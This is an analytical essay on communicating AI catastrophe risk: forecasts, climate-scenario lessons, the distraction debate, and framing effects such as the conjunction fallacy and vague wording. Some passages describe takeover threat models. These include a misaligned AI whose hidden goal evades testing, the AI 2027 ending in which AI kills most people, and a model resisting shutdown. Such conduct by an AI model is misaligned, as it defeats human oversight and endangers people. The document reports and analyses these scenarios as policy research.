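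AI models now match superforecasters on a general forecasting benchmark. This is a reason to take their estimates seriously on ordinary questions, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of a catastrophe in 2100. Agreement among models is also weak evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and their answers are far from independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10% across 241 models, with nine tenths of them answering between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 100%.

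Different definitions explain some of the widest gaps between estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. In this survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm to something like democracy. The 0.3% in the table is for a much larger catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, which is over 800 million people.

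Even so, the two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The institute's experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Together, these imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. If each of Saeri and colleagues' 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The risks overlap, and their definition includes harms that don't come from a single event, so the figure would be lower, but probably still well above 16%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and anyone who quotes them should do the same.

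### What happened with climate scenarios

Climate scientists have already debated whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and assigned no probabilities to them. Its 2001 assessment combined these scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

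The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year, arguing that policymakers could not judge the danger without knowing how likely the top of that range was. If the experts gave no probabilities, he argued, users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices and that nobody can measure their probability as a physicist would for a repeatable event. They feared that experts' guesses would hide the uncertainty instead of describing it.

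Schneider was proved right about users later in 2001, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability range for warming in *Science* that treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely, although the IPCC had never said they were. But this example doesn't answer Grübler and Nakićenović's objection. If a government asks how likely it is that AI will escape human control, the answer depends partly on what that government does next.

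A later scenario, RCP8.5, shows that a name can imply a probability. Researchers developed this high-emissions pathway for climate models around 2011. It assumes no climate policy, and its emissions were near the top of the range in the literature at the time. Many scientists and journalists came to call it "business as usual", which suggests that it will happen unless governments act. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it was an unlikely worst case, partly because it required coal use to increase about fivefold by 2100.

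Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, arguing that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1%. But a match over 15 years is weak evidence about coal use in 2100, because the pathways differ mainly later on. RCP8.5 is still useful for testing how badly things could go, but its label was misleading. Describing it as a high-end case would have prevented much of the confusion.

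A probability from 2011 would also have needed updating as solar and wind power became much cheaper. AI forecasts can go out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. Any probability in a report should therefore include the date it was estimated.

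The share of scenarios that reach an outcome also shouldn't be read as the probability of that outcome. The IPCC's 2022 assessment classified 1,202 emissions scenarios by how much warming they would cause, and 541 of them (45%) limited it to 2°C or less. But research teams wrote many of those scenarios specifically to find out how the world could meet that target, and one team can submit dozens of variations on a single idea.

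The same applies to AI. One of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios ends with a misaligned system that outperforms human experts, but this doesn't make the chance of that outcome 20%, because the office chose the five for variety. Likewise, the OECD's four scenarios don't each have a 25% chance.

### Between a single number and none

A report could instead give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) discusses interval probabilities, one of several methods researchers have suggested for expressing uncertainty. An interval probability gives a span, such as 0.5% to 5%, and describes someone's beliefs given what they know, not a measured frequency. A range can be enough to make a decision. A government whose threshold for acting is 0.2% should act at any probability in that span, while one whose threshold is 2% learns that the experts' disagreement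 affects its decision and that it should find out more. It is hard to decide where the range should end. Using two groups' medians makes it look too narrow, but the full set of answers to the extinction question runs from 0% to 100%, which is too wide to be informative.

Report writers can also rate their confidence separately from the probability. The IPCC does this with a scale based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree, so a reader can distinguish a well-supported 5% from a guess of 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who divide confidence into three parts: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. AI extinction estimates do badly on the first two. The third deserves more attention than it gets, because a government can use it to judge whether waiting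 for a study would be worthwhile.

Conditional forecasts fit scenarios better than either. A conditional forecast estimates the chance of an outcome if something else happens. The scenario can serve as the condition, so nobody has to estimate how likely it is. The experts' estimates under slow and rapid progress are conditional forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, those rates come to about 3% and 14%. An official can check whether AI has gained those capabilities and, if it has, use the higher estimate.

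But a conditional forecast doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an opposition party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. Its victory would predict a bad economy the following year without having caused it. Similarly, experts may expect rapid AI progress mainly in worlds where companies or countries are racing, and the racing could cause some of the extra risk. Slowing AI down might then reduce the risk by less than the table implies.

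Another approach is to look for policies that work in every scenario. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which events should make a government revise its plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They point out that officials can't tell from a forecast of 20% whether anything they do would change that probability.

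Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the same conclusion and favor policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Monitoring, incident reporting and contingency plans qualify because little is lost if the danger turns out to be small. A long halt in training the most capable models does not qualify, because it could be the best decision in the British office's Take-Off scenario but a waste in Slow Burn, where progress slows anyway. Anyone who supports or rejects a halt is therefore judging how likely those futures are, even if they don't state a probability.

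## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings of AI catastrophe take attention away from harms that are already happening. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, has three versions. The first is that people who hear that AI could wipe out humanity become less concerned about present harms, such as biased hiring software. The second is that journalists and politicians talk less about these harms because they are talking about extinction. The third is that money, staff and new laws go towards preventing a catastrophe instead of fixing these harms. Each version needs different evidence because one could be true without the others. For example, the public could stay just as worried about biased hiring software while a regulator moved all its staff to other work.

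### The case critics made in 2023

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) attributes two main complaints to the *Nature* editorial that provoked Price's argument for a low bar. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In a passage Price quotes, the editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

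In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues named the harms they thought the pause letter had ignored: companies exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it treats software as responsible for what its makers do. This is a subtler kind of distraction, since someone could remain very worried about biased hiring software and still blame "the AI" instead of the company that sold it.

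Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, told Reuters that the letter, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The institute's major donors included Elon Musk's foundation, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

It is hard to test whether warnings of catastrophe help AI companies, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They add that industries such as tobacco have usually played down their products' dangers, and they cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI's staff agreements kept them from alerting regulators to safety risks. The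 whistleblower point is weak, since a company could welcome vague talk of distant dangers and still suppress specific complaints. One of them, Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the argument.

Technology executives have also argued against focusing on catastrophe. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Companies can have commercial reasons to advertise a catastrophe or to dismiss it, but those reasons do not affect how likely it is.

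### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

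Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductory texts on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability to cause each outcome. They realised that this question mixed likelihood with severity, so in the second study they asked separately about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. They used all three measures in the third study.

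The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
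|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by luck. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is statistically convincing.

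The only sign of distraction is a fall in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The fall did not recur in the third study, and that study's published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for any of the three ratings. But the two studies' results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the third study had no British participants, so a small effect among British readers remains possible.

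Participants rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. The scale may not measure impact very well, since catastrophe scored no higher on it than bias or job losses.

The design also limits what the results can show about distraction. Survey participants can rate every risk highly, but a minister with limited time has to choose which to address. The first two studies asked participants to rank outcomes by impact, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction might replace one about deepfakes. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following months of coverage.

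Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public reading headlines, not officials, political agendas or budgets. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals only. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

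### The finite pool of worry

Before the argument about AI, the psychologist Elke Weber had proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Research after the 2008 recession seemed to support this idea, because concern about climate change fell as economic worries grew. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test of the idea.

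*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of its four measures of the perceived seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. During a lockdown, 55% of participants still considered climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the opposite.

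What people talked about changed much more. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. The addition of tweets containing the word "covid" explains little of this fall. They made up only about 1.5% of the total, enough to reduce the climate share to about 0.143%.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found a similar pattern in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans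 shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020.

Some studies find that a new crisis draws worry away from existing problems. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people saw air pollution as less of a health risk in 2022 than in 2018–2019. But the researchers surveyed different people each time and switched from face-to-face interviews to an online survey, which could explain some of the change. In experiments, Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, while *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures* found no such effect in Germany.

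A survey from Ukraine is evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, in which concern about one threat reduces concern about others. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed responses from 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported the least impact. The difference remained after adjusting for age, gender and region. If the pool were finite, the people most affected by the war should have been less worried about extreme weather. However, a single survey can't show that the war caused the extra worry, and some people may simply choose the top of every scale.

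Warnings of AI catastrophe would probably draw less attention away from other problems than the pandemic did. COVID-19 closed schools and workplaces, and no warning about AI has changed daily life that much. Concerns about biased software and human extinction also both involve AI, so reading about one may remind people of the other. Still, in the climate research, people stayed worried about climate change while posting about it far less. Worry and attention therefore need separate tests, and Hoes and Gilardi's results on worry can't settle what happened to public discussion of AI.

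### What journalists and politicians discuss

News coverage offers little evidence that extinction risk has displaced other AI harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract negative effects of AI from 16,312 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common of six categories, appearing in about half of the articles. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks, and appeared in roughly 7% to 9% of articles in several regions.

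Journalists also focus more than researchers on tangible harms, such as misinformation and misuse, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). But an average over almost three years could hide a burst of coverage after the pause letter, and a front-page interview about extinction counts the same as a short item about a chatbot.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT came out. Coverage of present harms and coverage of catastrophic risks could both have grown. But journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining which ones they meant. This doesn't help readers who are worried about deepfakes or about losing control of AI.

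Whether present harms are losing attention can depend on whether one looks at their share of coverage or the number of articles about them. Suppose a newspaper publishes 90 articles on present harms from AI and 10 on extinction in one year, then 240 on present harms and 60 on extinction the next. The share about present harms falls from 90% to 80%, while the number rises from 90 to 240. Critics and defenders of extinction warnings could each cite an accurate figure from the same coverage.

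Warnings of extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns focused on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long.

The Bletchley summit is probably the critics' best example of warnings of catastrophe drawing politicians' attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the wider harms to society. Swoboda and colleagues defend the focus by comparing it with climate summits, which put global warming ahead of more local problems such as air pollution. The comparison only partly works, because a biased model can be sold in dozens of countries, which makes it an international problem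 too.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords also took up the critics' argument, calling apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article adds that a focus on immediate harms can also fail to capture AI's effects on people in the Global South. Attention to some present harms can therefore draw attention away from others, even when nobody mentions extinction.

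*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports by AI committees in 18 US states. None of the reports addressed the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. The committees discussed present harms, but often only briefly, and they emphasised AI's benefits more. At least in these states, enthusiasm for AI is a more plausible reason for neglecting present harms than fear of catastrophe.

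The evidence on this question is still limited. A good test would count parliamentary speeches and hearings over time and check whether time spent on catastrophe replaced time spent on present harms, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Money, staff and laws

Lawmakers have continued to act on present harms since 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024, the same year he vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks. Migineishvili and colleagues note that the number of AI-related laws enacted by American states rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024.

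These examples show that warnings of catastrophe haven't made lawmakers forget present harms altogether, but they can't show whether lawmakers would have done more without the warnings. Such warnings didn't cause the most obvious setback to laws on present harms. The Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies because it considered them barriers to innovation, and it proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected.

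The funding figures are hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute alone has received more than $600 million, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend a total of more than $200 million on AI's current harms. A critic could reasonably object to this imbalance, but it would be evidence of distraction only if the institute's money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. If the donors would have given it to medical research instead, work on present harms lost nothing.

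Grants to individual organisations are more informative because they can be compared over time. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the pause letter, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru works, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. This is a tiny sample, two recipients of one foundation's money, and funders can take years to change their priorities, so a later shift would not appear in these figures.

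Evidence about staff is even scarcer. A researcher who takes a job studying loss of control can't spend the same hours studying bias, so catastrophic risk work probably draws some talent away from present harms. But some of these researchers might otherwise have worked on something unrelated to AI, and there are no good figures on how many.

Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the use of extinction estimates in policy, once believed that warnings of catastrophe would distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's study came out, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions, which the study measured, from advocacy groups' influence on policy, and thought the fears of distraction had proved unfounded for both. He believed that groups focused on catastrophe and groups focused on present harms had often benefited from each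 other's work since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

### When the two help each other and when they compete

Narayanan's observation fits a broader argument that work on one of the two worries usually makes work on the other easier or more valuable. Price argued that responsible regulation has to deal with both, and that ignoring either would hamper it. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

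People who disagree about which AI risks to emphasize can still support some of the same policies. Gebru and colleagues, who criticized the pause letter, agreed with its proposal for watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic media. They also wanted companies to document their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products do. An inspector could use the same documentation to look for bias and for dangerous capabilities. Similarly, one incident reporting system can collect both cases of fraud and near misses with AI agents.

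However, many measures help with only present harms or only catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for instance, could reduce present harms, but some accounts of existential risk imply that it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Testing whether a model resists being shut down does not help someone whose classmates are sharing a sexual deepfake of them. Even measures that help with both can involve a choice, because an outside evaluator with two weeks to examine a model has to decide what to test.

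Catastrophic risks and present harms are most likely to compete directly when a resource is fixed, such as an agency's staff or the time available for a hearing. Suppose an agency has 20 analysts working on present harms. If warnings of catastrophe persuade the government to pay for ten more analysts, the original 20 can carry on their work. But if the budget is frozen and the agency reassigns five of them to catastrophic risks, work on present harms loses a quarter of its staff. Budgets are easier to expand over several years than within one, so any diversion is likely to be worst soon after concern about catastrophe rises.

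Present harms and warnings of catastrophe compete for space whenever a report has a page limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dropped the sections on bias and privacy but kept the one on loss of control, though lack of space was not the stated reason for narrowing the report. The competition is greater in a summary or a press release. The United Nations announcement, for example, quoted warnings of catastrophe and never mentioned deepfakes.

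## How do detail, wording and summaries change what readers conclude?

A report can give catastrophe a sensible amount of space and still mislead readers about how likely it is. They judge likelihood partly by how easily they can picture an event, and assign their own probabilities to words such as "could". Many read only a summary or a news article.

### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment on 115 professional forecasters. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

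The estimate for both an invasion and a suspension of relations should have been no higher than the estimate for a suspension alone, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A sudden break in relations is hard to picture, but an invasion supplies a reason for it, so the longer story feels more believable even though it requires more events to happen.

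In Tversky and Kahneman's better-known test, 85% of participants thought that Linda, who had cared about social justice as a student, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Critics replied that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This objection is weaker against the forecasting experiment, because each participant saw only one version.

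Suppose a report describes losing control of AI in five steps. A company automates its research, the resulting system has a goal nobody intended, tests miss the goal, the company gives the system wide access, and nobody can stop what it does next. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before, the chance of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Each step looks like a good bet, so a reader could easily finish the story thinking that it will probably happen, when the odds are about five to one against.

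But 17% is only the chance of losing control of AI by this particular route, so it doesn't show that losing control is unlikely. People could also lose control in other ways, so the total chance must be at least 17% and may be much higher.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give an estimate that is far too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The steps in the AI story are linked in the same way, since a company that misses a hidden goal has less reason to restrict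 the system. If the first step is 70% likely and each of the four later steps is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story is 57% likely.

### One detailed story and its critics

The best-known detailed story about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up its own research. China merges its AI companies' efforts and steals one of OpenBrain's models. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on with a misaligned system, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company rebuilds its AI more safely and people keep control, though a small group holds enormous power.

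The story is full of exact figures, such as OpenBrain earning $35 billion and 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in 2026. The authors acknowledged that they were describing only one of many possible futures, but they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Writing out the whole story made them notice connections they had missed, and its concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what one would look like, and he hoped that a concrete scenario would give others something to disagree with. Kokotajlo similarly said on the Lawfare podcast that very few people were using concrete stories to think about superintelligence.

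There are good reasons to write a detailed scenario like AI 2027, but they apply mainly to researchers, who will examine it critically. A minister who reads it once gets the vivid story but not the debate that follows. JD Vance, the US vice president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Readers can also draw an unintended lesson. For example, China's theft of an American model may seem like a reason to race harder, although racing leads to extinction in the worse ending.

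The blogger titotal criticised the model behind the dates. The model was partly based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and one version assumed that each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the last. The OECD's fastest scenario makes the same assumption. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later doublings together take only another 45, however many there are. The curve so reaches tasks of infinite length after 50 months, whether AI starts from one-minute tasks or one-day tasks. Under this assumption, evidence about what AI can do today hardly affects the date.

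The authors agreed that a graph they had shared online did not show a typical run of their model, and they dropped one argument for accelerating growth. They have since said the task-length method has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about whether the trend will speed up. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The authors found this somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs themselves and admitted they might have been biased towards confirming their views.

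The two lead forecasters also changed their forecast dates. The table uses figures from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to show the date by which each forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
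| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither median was 2027, even when the story came out. The story used 2027 because it was the mode, the single year its writers thought most likely. Someone can consider 2027 the likeliest year and still think AI will probably reach that level later, just as seven is the likeliest total on two dice but most throws give another total.

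When the AI Futures Project published new estimates, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Measured from 2027 to December 2030, Kokotajlo's delay looks like almost four years, but his median had moved by only about two and a half. The AI Futures Project complained about these errors, though it admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The title *AI 2027* made the confusion likely, because a year in a title looks like a prediction. In November 2025 the project added a note to the story saying it did not know when the kind of AI described there would arrive.

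The dates then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a different milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project later shortened its estimates slightly again and clarified that they assumed AI would develop as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. It had not been consistent about this before. Quoting one of the new dates without that condition makes the milestone sound closer than the forecasters may expect it to be.

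### What moves people and what informs them

Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests that readers will find a detailed story more convincing than they should. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued instead that readers dismiss *AI 2027* as unrealistic because people are bad at imagining exponential growth. Both could be right about different readers, but neither claim comes from an experiment with *AI 2027* itself.

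Trippenbach and two of the other authors work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI risk, and they set out to find which messages would help. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Having to choose prevented them from calling everything important, as they could with ordinary ratings.

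Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores, and those about existential risk came last. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Taken together, the other two mental health messages were picked as best about as often as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one message can strongly affect a theme's score.

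Trippenbach and colleagues also left a qualification out of their abstract, which describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In their results, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only how messages compare with one another, not how many people each one moves. The survey also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

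The larger problem for policy report writers is that these were campaign messages for the public. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. Campaigners can use that tendency, but report writers should correct for it by stating how common the harm is. Jobs also came first in the test, although the evidence on AI's overall effect on employment was mixed. A report that ordered its risks by this ranking would therefore open with one of its less settled findings.

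The results fit reasonably well with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more dangerous, because someone can believe a warning without wanting to act on it.

### "Likely", "could" and "cannot be ruled out"

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. A State Department official had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

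The IPCC tried to prevent misunderstanding of its probability terms by defining them. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues tested these definitions on members of the public in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range next to the words.

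If people read AI reports in the same way, a harm that is "very likely" to continue, such as fraud, would seem less certain than it is, and a "very unlikely" catastrophe would seem more probable. Present-day harms and catastrophes would then seem closer in likelihood than intended.

Most AI reports don't define their likelihood terms the way the IPCC does, and their most common words are even vaguer. Bengio and colleagues use "plausible" for everything from a plateau in AI progress to a dramatic acceleration. The word is accurate for each possibility, but it doesn't show which is more likely.

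"Could" may also make an extreme outcome seem more likely than the writer intends. In experiments published in 2013, Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that people use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, such as the longest time a journey might take. Yet people who are told that something "can" happen tend to think it fairly probable. If "could" works the same way, a writer who says "AI could cause human extinction" to describe the worst case may leave readers thinking that extinction is a serious prospect, even if the writer considers it remote.

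"Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence but gives no probability. A company that can't rule out its model helping novices make biological weapons might think the chance is 40%, or might think it is 0.1% but have run only a small test. The phrase is useful when the writer also says what the test measured and what result would have been reassuring. Without those details, a worried reader will take the phrase as a warning, while a sceptical one will conclude that the company found nothing.

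Whether a phrase draws attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't can matter as much as the probability it conveys. Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that most people would recommend a medical treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help, but most would not if its success was "quite uncertain", even though people attached similar probabilities to the two phrases. "Extinction is possible" and "extinction is doubtful" could likewise describe the same estimate and lead a minister to opposite decisions.

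Evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust only slightly, though some authors may prefer vague words because they fear losing that trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed when a fact came with a statement of uncertainty, but trusted the figure and its source only a little less. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of this drop, and numerical ranges reduced trust very little. However, these experiments dealt with facts such as unemployment figures, which are much easier to estimate than the chance of an AI catastrophe.

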